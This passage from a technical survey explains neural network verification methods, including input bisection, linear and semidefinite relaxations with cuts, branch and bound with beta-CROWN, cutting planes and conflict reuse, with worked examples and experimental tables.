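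Wang and colleagues cut each side of an input region of width w into N equal parts and bound the excess width of the output interval by 2L·w/N. However, their formula for the combined output includes only the N boxes along the region's diagonal. Covering the whole region takes Nᵈ boxes when there are d inputs.

For example, let f be the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) over d inputs, each between −1 and 1. The true maximum is d, and the verifier has to prove f ≤ d + ½. An input whose range is still −1 to 1 adds 2 to the interval bound, while one whose range the verifier has halved adds at most 1. Every box where the proof succeeds must therefore be cut in every dimension, which takes 2ᵈ boxes.

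| Method | 5 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that the Lipschitz bound guarantees are enough | 40⁵ ≈ 10⁸ | 6,272⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²⁹⁷⁷ |
| Boxes that bisection with interval bounds needs | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ |
| Boxes needed with the chord relaxation | 1 | 1 |

The Lipschitz guarantee greatly overestimates the splitting needed even for five inputs, but the amount bisection actually needs is also impractical for 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. Symbolic intervals do no better than plain ones here because both neurons for an uncut input are unstable. The chord relaxation needs no cut, as in the one-input example.

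Wang and colleagues tried ReluVal on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It proved 39.4% of 5,000 test images robust to changes of at most 5 in each pixel value. Twenty rounds of halving produce about a million boxes, but each box is cut in at most 20 of the 784 dimensions. With this many inputs, most of the precision has to come from the relaxation.

### Splitting with linear relaxations

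In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied input splitting when the verifier uses linear programming on each piece. They prove their main results for networks with one hidden layer, where f(x) is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs with weights cᵢ. The linear program maximizes this sum over all inputs and neuron outputs that satisfy the relaxed constraints, and the maximum is the verifier's upper bound on f(x) for that piece.

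Splitting can never raise this optimum. To see why, take a neuron with input z and bounds l ≤ 0 ≤ u on the whole region, and bounds l′ and u′ on a piece, with l ≤ l′ ≤ 0 ≤ u′ ≤ u. The relaxation requires the neuron's output a to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Only the last constraint, the chord, changes on the piece. Both the old chord and the new one are straight lines, so it is enough to compare them at the ends of the smaller interval:

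- At z = l′, the new chord is at 0, and the old one is at u(l′ − l)/(u − l), which is at least 0.
- At z = u′, the new chord is at u′. The old one is higher by l(u′ − u)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because neither l nor u′ − u is positive.

The new chord therefore never rises above the old one. Every point that the relaxation allows on the piece was already allowed on the whole region, and a maximum over a subset cannot be larger. This holds for every piece, so the largest of their maxima cannot exceed the maximum for the whole region.

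The proof requires each neuron's bounds on the piece to lie inside its bounds on the whole region. Anderson and colleagues say the result extends to several layers, and the proof does extend if the bounds are nested this way at every layer.

*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows that for one hidden layer the remaining error is at most L times the diameter of the largest piece. L is a constant for the relaxation on a particular piece, so this bound guarantees that the optimum converges to the true maximum only if a single L works for all pieces.

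### Cuts along hyperplanes

A finite partition can remove the error completely for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron's input is zero along a hyperplane in the input space, and Anderson and colleagues cut the region along all of these hyperplanes. Within each piece, every neuron is always active or always inactive, so its relaxation coincides with the ReLU and the linear program is exact. For neurons in the first layer, this is the same as splitting them into active and inactive cases.

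Many of the 2ⁿ sign patterns of n neurons may be impossible when the network has few inputs. A standard result in geometry is that n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) pieces. For 50 neurons and five inputs, as in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, this gives at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ sign patterns. Splitting the input region into these pieces would make only the first of the network's six hidden layers exact.

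A single hyperplane cut can make a neuron stable when no finite number of box cuts can. For example, suppose a neuron's input is x + y, where x and y each range from −1 to 1. A cut along x + y = 0 makes the neuron stable on both pieces, but any finite division of the square into boxes leaves part of that diagonal in the interior of some box. The disadvantage of hyperplane cuts is that the pieces are no longer boxes. A linear program needs only one additional constraint per cut, but a method based on intervals has to enclose each piece in a box again, which loses some of the gain.

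### Choosing one cut

Anderson and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing a single hyperplane. The largest gap between the chord and the ReLU occurs at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). If the relaxed and true problems have an optimal input in common, the total error is at most the sum of

cᵢ · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

over the neurons with positive cᵢ. Neurons with negative weight add nothing, because the program then wants their outputs as low as possible, and the lower constraints are already exact there. Cutting along a neuron's hyperplane removes its term, so the rule picks the neuron with the largest one. For instance, a neuron with weight 1 and bounds −1 and 1 has a term of 0.5. It takes priority over a neuron with weight 2 and bounds −0.2 and 3, whose term is 0.375.

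This minimizes an upper limit on the error, which may be a poor guide to the error itself. Consider

f(x, y) = 3ReLU(x) + 3ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − 2ReLU(y − ½)

with x and y between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 3.5. The bounds depend on the relaxation and the cut:

| Relaxation | No cut | Cut at x = 0 | Cut at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Linear program | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

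The rule selects x = 0, because each of the two neurons that depend on x has a term of 1.5, while the neuron ReLU(y) has 0.5. But the linear program is already exact for the x part at its maximum, so this cut doesn't improve the bound, whereas a cut at y = 0 removes the whole error. ReluVal's score would also be higher for x, which is the right choice for its symbolic intervals. A good rule therefore has to measure how much a cut improves the bound in use, which can differ from how much the input affects the network.

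Shadow prices are one such measure. In a linear program, a constraint's shadow price is the rate at which the optimum changes when the constraint's limit moves slightly. In the example, narrowing the range of x from either end leaves the linear optimum at 3.75, while raising the lower limit of y even slightly reduces it. Royo and colleagues used shadow prices in 2019 to choose where to split. Anderson and colleagues note that this method takes the ReLU structure into account through Lagrangian duality, the theory behind shadow prices, but can only halve boxes along the coordinate axes.

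Finding the best set of cuts is NP-hard in general. Anderson and colleagues prove this by reduction from a known hard problem, which is to choose K of n finite sets so that their union is as small as possible. They build a network with a first-layer neuron for each set and a second-layer neuron for each element, and connect the two when the set contains the element. With suitably loose bounds on the neurons' inputs, the linear optimum exceeds its value under a full partition by exactly 1/16 of the size of the union of the sets whose neurons remain uncut. Choosing the best n − K neurons to cut therefore solves the original problem.

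Anderson and colleagues write in their introduction that finding the best two-part partition is NP-hard, but the theorem is about choosing a set of neurons whose size is part of the problem. If the verifier makes only a single cut, along the hyperplane of one of n first-layer neurons, it can try all n cuts by solving 2n linear programs, which takes polynomial time. In the example above, this would find the cut at y = 0.

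### Splitting with semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations are tighter than linear ones but take more computation. They describe a ReLU with input z and output a exactly, using the conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a² = az, and then replace every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix. The matrix must have rank one for its entries to be actual products. Dropping the rank requirement leaves a convex problem that still allows every behavior of the network.

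Anderson and colleagues prove, again for one hidden layer, that splitting cannot loosen this bound either. The only constraint that depends on the size of the box has the form x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu for each input, with the matrix entry in place of x². The right-hand side is the chord of the parabola x² between l and u. Because the parabola is convex, the chord over a smaller interval lies below the old one on that interval, so the set of allowed matrices can only shrink.

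Their rule halves the range of the input that reaches farthest from zero. It comes from an error limit proportional to that distance, but the guarantee is weak because a cut reduces the distance in only one of the two halves. The verified quantity is the larger of the two halves' bounds, so the error limit for the whole region doesn't improve after one cut.

### What the cuts gained in experiments

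The first test used a network with one hidden layer that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. Anderson and colleagues tried to prove robustness around ten inputs, with changes of up to 0.1 in each measurement. The linear program failed on all ten without a cut but succeeded on all ten after one cut along the recommended hyperplane, and the average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. Cutting along either of the other two hyperplanes did not prove robustness for any input, and one of these cuts left the bound unchanged for every input.

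They then compared the two relaxations on larger networks with random weights. Smaller bounds are better, and "cut" means the input region was cut once, into two pieces. The first two rows are for networks with a 100-neuron layer followed by a five-neuron output layer, and the others are for networks with five inputs and layers of ten neurons.

| Network | Linear | Linear, cut | Semidefinite | Semidefinite, cut |
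|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, wide | 126.93 | 117.92 | 16.82 | 14.83 |
| 100 inputs, wide | 2,184.94 | 2,175.87 | 383.63 | 383.50 |
| 1 ten-neuron layer | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 3 ten-neuron layers | 626.96 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 34.36 |
| 6 ten-neuron layers | 326,743.55 | 326,743.34 | 3,245.41 | 3,050.69 |

One cut improved the linear bound by 31% in networks with one ten-neuron layer, but by almost nothing in those with three or more. Each layer adds relaxation error, and a cut chosen for the first layer does little to reduce the error from the others. One cut still improved the semidefinite bound by 5% to 20% in networks with two to six such layers. For the wide networks, Anderson and colleagues describe the linear improvement as 5% to 10%, although their measurements range from 0% to 8.31%.

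They recommend linear programs with cuts for shallow, wide networks and semidefinite programs with cuts for deep, narrow ones. The reason for the first recommendation is speed on networks larger than those they tested. With 100 inputs, the semidefinite program without a cut took 5.02 seconds, compared with 1.84 seconds for the linear program with a cut, and its bound was less than a fifth as large. Each row comes from a single random network, so the percentages are only rough.

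### Feedback systems

Splitting the input also helps when a network controls a machine. The network reads the current state, its output changes that state, and the process repeats. A verifier has to bound the states the system can reach after many steps, and each step's error feeds into the next. Anderson and colleagues cite 2018 work by Xiang and Johnson that verifies such controllers by dividing both the input set and the set of reachable states into boxes. They also cite a 2020 result by Everett and colleagues on how much the estimated output set shrinks when the verifier divides the inputs into a grid.

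The error can grow quickly even in a one-dimensional system. Suppose the next state is x − ½(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which equals x/2. The true range halves at every step, but plain intervals treat x and the controller's output as independent, so the computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. After ten steps from [−1, 1], the computed range is [−57.7, 57.7], while the true range is about [−0.001, 0.001].

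Cutting the initial range into n equal pieces divides the width of each final interval by n. To make every final interval at most 0.1 wide, the verifier needs 1,154 pieces for ten steps and about 66,500 for twenty. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it also grows with the number of state variables. Symbolic intervals need only one cut, at 0. On each half, one neuron is active and the other inactive, so the next state is exactly x/2 and the computed range is correct at every later step.

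## From 2017: splitting neurons into active and inactive cases

If a verifier cuts the input region along the hyperplane where a first-layer neuron's input is zero, that neuron has a single phase, active or inactive, on each side. A verifier can fix the phase of a neuron in any layer by adding the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 on the neuron's input z. The worst-case number of pieces then depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of network inputs, which is why verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons.

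### The triangle relaxation

The linear programs in the previous section require an unstable neuron's output a to be at least 0, at least its input z and at most the chord. These constraints enclose a triangle in the (z, a) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. The two lower sides are the ReLU's graph between l and u. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains this graph, so no other valid linear constraints on z and a alone can be tighter.

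Fixing the phase replaces the triangle with one of its two lower sides. In the active case a = z, and in the inactive case a = 0. Both are straight lines, so a linear program can represent them exactly.

On [−1, 1], the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 up to x = 0, rises to its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Both neurons are unstable. To maximize f, the linear program gives the first neuron its highest allowed output, (x + 1)/2, and the second its lowest, which is its true ReLU output. This gives a maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5.

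Splitting the first neuron gives two branches. In the inactive branch, x ≤ 0 and the bound is 0. In the active branch, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so the program maximizes x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) and the bound is 0.5. The larger bound, 0.5, is the true maximum, even though the second neuron is still unstable in the active branch.

### From Reluplex to branch and bound

Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some ReLUs, then repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time by changing a neuron's input or output. If it has to repair the same ReLU repeatedly, it splits that ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

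In 2018, Bunel and colleagues described Reluplex and other solvers of the time as forms of branch and bound. The loop is the same as in bisection, except that it splits neurons instead of input ranges. It starts with a single branch in which no neuron is fixed as active or inactive. A branch is finished once its bound proves f ≤ c. If the bound is too loose, the verifier chooses an unstable neuron and creates two branches, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. This description separates how bounds are computed from how neurons are chosen, and later work has improved both.

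### Why a split never loosens the linear program's bound

The two branches cover the region, so the larger of their bounds is sound. It is also no looser than the old bound. Each branch replaces the triangle with one of its lower sides and keeps the other constraints. The old program therefore allowed every point that the new one allows, so the new maximum cannot be larger. The verifier may also recompute the bounds of other neurons after a split. The proof still works if the new bounds lie inside the old ones, because each new triangle then lies inside the old one.

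The method is also complete. If k neurons are unstable at the start, the linear program is exact once the verifier has fixed all k phases. Either its constraints contradict each other, because no input has this combination of phases, or its optimum belongs to a real input. The verifier then has either a proof for that branch or a true counterexample. In the worst case it must solve linear programs for 2ᵏ final branches and 2ᵏ − 1 earlier ones, about two million in total for k = 20. Splitting neurons always ends if the arithmetic is exact, whereas bisecting the input region can run forever when the true maximum equals c.

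### Bound propagation with split constraints

Linear programs are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). A faster method, CROWN, starts at the output and works backward, replacing each layer's outputs with linear bounds until only the inputs remain. For an unstable neuron, it uses the chord as the upper bound on a and αz as the lower bound, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. However, CROWN maximizes the resulting linear function over the whole input box and ignores the constraint (z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0) that defines the branch.

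Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include these constraints. (Their first author had also led the work on ReluVal.) They derive lower bounds, but the steps are the same for an upper bound on f:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its chord if the weight is positive and with αz if it is negative. Use exactly z or 0 for a neuron whose phase is fixed. This gives f ≤ Σ cⱼzⱼ + d.
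3. For every split neuron in the layer, choose a multiplier βⱼ ≥ 0. Add βⱼzⱼ to the right-hand side if the neuron is active and subtract it if the neuron is inactive.
4. Write each zⱼ in terms of the previous layer's outputs and return to step 2, until only the inputs remain.

Step 3 is the new one, and it is sound for any β ≥ 0. In the active branch zⱼ ≥ 0, so adding βⱼzⱼ cannot make the right-hand side smaller. In the inactive branch zⱼ ≤ 0, so subtracting βⱼzⱼ cannot either. The final result is f(x) ≤ A·x + d for every input in the branch, where A and d depend on α and β. If the input box has center x₀ and extends ε in each direction, the largest value of the right-hand side is

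A·x₀ + ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|) + d.

The extra term raises the linear function inside the branch but lowers it elsewhere in the box. Inputs in the box but outside the branch are often the ones that make the bound loose.

We can see this by splitting the second neuron in the example instead of the first. In its active branch, x ≥ 0.5 and f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x. Over the whole box [−1, 1], this bound reaches 3 at x = −1, which is outside the branch. Adding β(x − 0.5) with β = 1.5 makes the bound a constant 0.75. In the inactive branch, f ≤ (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 over the box. Subtracting β(x − 0.5) with β = 0.5 again gives 0.75.

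CROWN's bound before the split, with the best α, was also 0.75, so with β = 0 the split would have made the bound four times as large. The larger bound would still have been sound, and the verifier could have kept 0.75 instead.

Wang and colleagues improve α and β with a few steps of gradient ascent, and can stop at any time because every allowed value gives a valid bound. They prove that the best α and β give the optimum of the linear program with the same neuron bounds l and u. The multipliers β are the dual variables of the split constraints. The proof for linear programs therefore shows that a split cannot loosen the bound at this optimum.

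The multipliers can also be used to detect impossible branches. In the example, the first neuron cannot be inactive while the second is active, because that requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The bound without multipliers is f ≤ 1 − 2x. If we subtract βx for the first neuron and add (β + 2)(x − 0.5) for the second, the right-hand side becomes −β/2, which falls without limit as β grows. CROWN alone cannot detect such branches, so earlier verifiers had to call a linear programming solver to be complete.

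The 2021 experiments used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They tested 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour each. Both methods in this table choose neurons by the same rule.

| Network | Linear programs: mean time (s) | Timeouts | β-CROWN: mean time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,367.8 | 36% | 226.1 | 6% |
| Wide | 2,871.1 | 49% | 118.3 | 3% |
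| Deep | 2,750.8 | 39% | 6.1 | 0% |

On the Base network, the linear programming method processed about 1,000 branches per property, at roughly 2.3 seconds each, while β-CROWN processed about 510,000, at less than half a millisecond each. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since β-CROWN ran on a GPU and the linear programming times came from an earlier publication.

Many fast splits can also work better than one slow relaxation. On a network for handwritten digits, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of 200 test images robust in an average of 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite method proved 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image.

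### Updating the other neurons' bounds

Splitting the second neuron left the example's bound at 0.75 because the first neuron's chord was still based on x ranging from −1 to 1. β-CROWN can also optimize the bounds of hidden neurons, but a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so implementations usually compute these bounds once at the start and keep them.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, introduced a cheaper way to update them. In a branch, a split constraint yields a linear condition a·x + c ≤ 0 that every relevant input must satisfy. If aᵢ > 0, then

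xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σ_{j≠i} min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ,

where each minimum is over the current range of xⱼ. If aᵢ < 0, the same expression is a lower limit on xᵢ. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks each side of the input box to these limits. The new box still contains every input that satisfies the condition, so clipping is sound. The verifier then evaluates the linear bounds it has already stored for each hidden neuron on the smaller box. The functions are the same and the box is smaller, so no hidden neuron's bounds can get looser.

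In the example, clipping shrinks the box to [−1, 0.5] in one branch and [0.5, 1] in the other.

| Branch | No multiplier | Best β | Best β after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neuron inactive, x ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Second neuron active, x ≥ 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With clipping, splitting either neuron gives the true maximum. In the first branch, the chord over [−1, 0.5] is (x + 1)/3, which equals 0.5 at x = 0.5. In the second branch, the first neuron is always active.

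With several inputs, the clipped box usually contains points that violate the condition. Suppose x and y range from −1 to 1, the branch requires x + y ≤ −1, and another neuron has the input x + 2y + 0.5. The maximum of this input over the full box is 3.5. Relaxed clipping gives x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, which lowers the maximum to 0.5, so the neuron remains unstable.

"Complete clipping" instead bounds each neuron directly under the condition. It subtracts β(x + y + 1) from the neuron's input, and the maximum over the full box becomes

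|1 − β| + |2 − β| + 0.5 − β.

This function of β consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so the verifier only has to find which of these two points gives the lowest value. At β = 2 the function equals −0.5, which proves that the neuron is inactive throughout the branch. When there are several conditions, the method optimizes one multiplier at a time.

For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, rerunning bound propagation in full took 10 seconds per branch, while re-evaluating the stored bounds took 0.3 seconds. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round. A commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy, even when Zhou and colleagues stopped it after ten iterations. On some problems, clipping reduced the number of branches by up to 96%.

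### Choosing the neuron

A widely used rule, BaBSR, estimates from the existing bounds how much each split would help. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few splits with the best estimates, computes the bounds each would actually give, and picks the best. On the Base network, FSB cut β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use spurious counterexamples to make the choice. When the linear upper bound A·x + d exceeds c, it does so at a corner of the input box: xᵢ takes its upper limit if Aᵢ is positive and its lower limit if Aᵢ is negative. If this corner turns out to be a spurious counterexample, each unstable neuron gets the score

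|coefficient of the neuron in the bound| × (chord − ReLU at the counterexample).

A neuron scores 0 if the bound uses its lower line, because the verifier can already adjust that line through α. The chord is fixed by l and u, so only a split or tighter values of l and u can improve it.

Li and colleagues motivate the score with an example of two equally weighted neurons, whose inputs range over [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the counterexample, these inputs are 8 and 0, so the chord is too high by 1 at the first neuron and by 2 at the second. The second neuron is therefore the better one to split, although its range is narrower. This is a good argument against choosing by width, but it doesn't show that the choice requires a counterexample. The largest possible gaps are 1.8 and 2, so the rule that Anderson and colleagues derived for first-layer neurons would also select the second neuron.

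Using a corner of the box can also hide the error. In the example with ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), the counterexample is always −1 or 1, where the first neuron's chord touches the ReLU. Both neurons therefore score 0, although splitting the first would complete the proof. At the linear program's optimum, x = 0.5, the first neuron's gap is 0.25. This problem should be less common with many inputs, because a given neuron is rarely at the end of its range at a corner of the box.

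The measured results are mixed. The table gives means over each benchmark, with the new rule in the columns headed DRG (directional relaxation gap).

| Network | BaBSR branches | DRG branches | FSB branches | BaBSR time (s) | DRG time (s) | FSB time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
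| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

On the Wide network, the median number of branches fell from 5 to 4 while the mean rose, so a few hard properties caused the increase. FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and was slower than the new rule only on the Deep network. Even on that network, the counterexample contributed little. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the center of the input box instead of at the counterexample, the mean was 11 branches, so most of the improvement over BaBSR must come from other parts of the score.

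### Constraints on several neurons

Since the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, a verifier can only get a tighter result without splitting by adding constraints that involve several neurons. In the example, let a₁ and a₂ be the two neurons' outputs. The quantity a₁ − 2a₂ is 0 when both neurons are inactive, at most 0.5 when only the first is active, and at most 0.5 when both are active. The fourth combination, with only the second active, is impossible. The constraint a₁ − 2a₂ ≤ 0.5 is therefore valid on the whole region, and adding it to the linear program gives the exact maximum. The verifier examines the cases once to find the constraint, then continues with a single problem.

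Computing such constraints for every group of neurons takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only two or three neurons, chosen by a score adapted from a branching rule. They restrict the coefficients to −1, 0 and 1, and apply them to the difference between each neuron's output and one of its linear bounds. This leaves 4 combinations of coefficients for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the method computes a bound under every choice of phases and keeps the loosest, so the constraint holds in every case.

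The method then uses the constraints to tighten the bounds on all neurons. Shmuel and Katz prove, by induction over the rounds of tightening, that the resulting bounds are sound and no looser than the single-neuron bounds the method started from. Each new constraint follows from valid ones, and each round may replace a bound only with one at least as tight.

They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, three neurons that compute absolute values, and two ReLUs. The property requires the output to be at least 0, but single-neuron bounds give a range of [−0.15, 40.1], which is slightly too loose. Eight constraints on the two ReLUs tighten the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves the property. Applying the method to almost all the neurons takes 12 constraints and gives the same range.

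In experiments with the verifier Marabou, the partial method solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 for single-neuron bounds and 94 for constraints on nearly all neurons. Marabou used the new constraints only before its first split, because recomputing them in every branch would take too long. One network with eight layers of 100 neurons accounted for 65 of the 99 queries gained over single-neuron bounds, while on another network the number solved did not change. The networks used various activation functions, mostly leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

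### Cutting planes from finished branches

Standard branch and bound does not reuse information from a finished branch elsewhere in the search. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduce BICCOS, a method that turns finished branches into new constraints. It represents the phase of neuron i with a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation also allows values in between.

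Suppose the verifier finishes the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active, so

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

In general, if the branch has p active neurons and some inactive ones, the constraint is

(sum of sᵢ over the active neurons) − (sum of sᵢ over the inactive neurons) ≤ p − 1.

The left-hand side can reach p only if every neuron has the same phase as in the finished branch, so the constraint excludes only that combination. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut. This cut excludes real inputs, but the verifier has already proved them safe, so the search for a violation remains sound. However, a bound computed with the cut may no longer hold for the excluded inputs.

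Such a cut has no effect in the other branches of the same search, because each of them gives the opposite phase to at least one neuron from the finished branch. If neuron 1 is active, for instance, then s₁ = 1 and s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1 already holds. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works without them. If having neuron 3 inactive is enough for the proof, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, which is useful where neuron 1 is active. The shortened cut is always at least as strong as the original. Each extra active neuron adds sᵢ to the left-hand side and 1 to the right, and each extra inactive neuron subtracts sᵢ from the left, so any values that satisfy the shorter cut also satisfy the longer one.

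BICCOS also begins with several short searches that split neurons in different orders, because a cut from one search can help another. Suppose we want to prove f ≤ 0.6 in the two-neuron example. A search that splits the first neuron proves this in the inactive branch, where the bound is 0, and produces the cut s₁ ≥ 1. A search that splits the second neuron without updating the other bounds gets a bound of 0.75 in both branches, which is too high. Adding the cut makes the first neuron's output exactly x and lowers both bounds to 0.5.

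Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on competition benchmarks with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On the two sets from 2024, it verified 125 and 140 properties, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN without cuts. General-purpose cuts from an integer programming solver gave no improvement on these networks. On the older benchmarks, the largest gain was for a CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images proved robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. The average time also rose, from 6.4 to 17.8 seconds, partly because BICCOS solved harder properties.

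### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Many applications involve a series of similar queries about one network. For example, a program may verify one radius after another to find the largest safe perturbation of an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries conflicts from finished branches over to later queries. A conflict is a combination of phases that no violating input can have. Every finished branch supplies one, even if the query ends with a counterexample or a timeout.

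A conflict from one query remains valid for a later, narrower query. Let q₁ = ⟨N, P₁, Q₁⟩ and q₂ = ⟨N, P₂, Q₂⟩ be two queries about the same network. Elsaleh and colleagues call q₂ a refinement of q₁ if every input that satisfies P₂ also satisfies P₁, and every output that satisfies Q₂ also satisfies Q₁. "Refinement" here means a narrower query, not a finer abstraction as it does elsewhere.

Suppose an input x violates the property in q₂. Then x satisfies P₂ and therefore P₁, and N(x) satisfies Q₂ and therefore Q₁, so x also violates the property in q₁. Both queries use the same network, so each neuron has the same phase at x in both. A combination of phases that is impossible for q₁ is therefore also impossible for q₂.

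A conflict on a smaller input region may not be a conflict on a larger region that contains it. In the two-neuron example, suppose an output above 0.4 is a violation. On the input region [−1, 0], the second neuron is never active, so "second neuron active" is a conflict. It is not a conflict on [−1, 1], because the input 0.55 makes this neuron active and gives an output of 0.45, which is a violation.

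The verifier passes the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of logical conditions. After the verifier computes the bounds in each branch, the solver checks whether the phases fixed so far are compatible with the conflicts. If they are not, the branch is finished. The solver may also derive new phases. For example, if "neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive" is a conflict and neuron 1 is active, then neuron 2 must be active, so the verifier doesn't need to split it.

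Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. In the first, they used a form of binary search to look for the robustness radius of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Each query inherited conflicts only from queries with larger radii, as the proof requires. The mean time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

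The second task combined neuron splitting with input bisection on queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, the program halved the widest input range, and both halves inherited the conflicts found so far. Over the 491 queries that needed at least one bisection, the mean time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. On average, the verifier recorded only 7.9 conflicts per query and used them just 1.7 times to finish a branch or fix a phase. A single use can save a lot of work if it happens before the verifier has created many branches.

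The third task was to explain a traffic sign classifier's decisions by finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the class. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels in the same time. The recorded conflicts may include phases that the proof did not need, because the program does not shorten them the way BICCOS shortens its cuts. Shorter conflicts would apply in more branches, but finding them would take more computation.

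## From 2019: merging neurons and splitting them again

Splitting a neuron into cases divides the verification problem but leaves the network unchanged. In 2019, Elboher and colleagues introduced a method that instead shrinks the network by merging groups of similar neurons into single neurons. The merging ensures that the smaller network N̄ never outputs less than the original network N, so an upper bound proved for N̄ also holds for N. If N̄ is too coarse, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. The threshold c stays fixed throughout, whereas other methods refine by changing it.

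### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

To ensure that merging neurons can only raise the network's output, the method must change each neuron's value in the direction that raises the output. Most neurons have no single such direction, because increasing their value raises the output through some edges and lowers it through others. The method therefore first copies each hidden neuron and divides its outgoing edges among the copies.

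First, it replaces every hidden neuron with two copies. Both keep all the incoming edges, so both have the same value as the original. The "pos" copy keeps only the outgoing edges with positive weights, and the "neg" copy keeps only those with negative weights.

The second step works backward from the output. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value never lowers the network's output, and "dec" if lowering its value never lowers the output. The output counts as inc. The method makes two copies of each neuron in the preceding layer, one that keeps only the edges to inc neurons and one that keeps only the edges to dec neurons. A pos neuron that feeds inc neurons is inc, and a pos neuron that feeds dec neurons is dec. For neg neurons, the labels are reversed.

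For example, suppose a neuron has edges of weight 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and an edge of weight 4 to a dec neuron. It becomes three neurons: a pos-inc copy with the edge of weight 2, a pos-dec copy with the edge of weight 4, and a neg-dec copy with the edge of weight −1. Together the copies send the next layer what the original sent, so the network computes the same function. No neuron needs more than four copies, but an ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200.

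### The merge rule

The method can merge two neurons if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same type. The new neuron gets these weights:

- The weight to each neuron in the next layer is the sum of the two old weights.
- The weight from each neuron in the previous layer is the larger of the two old weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.

A bias acts like the weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1, so the second rule covers biases too.

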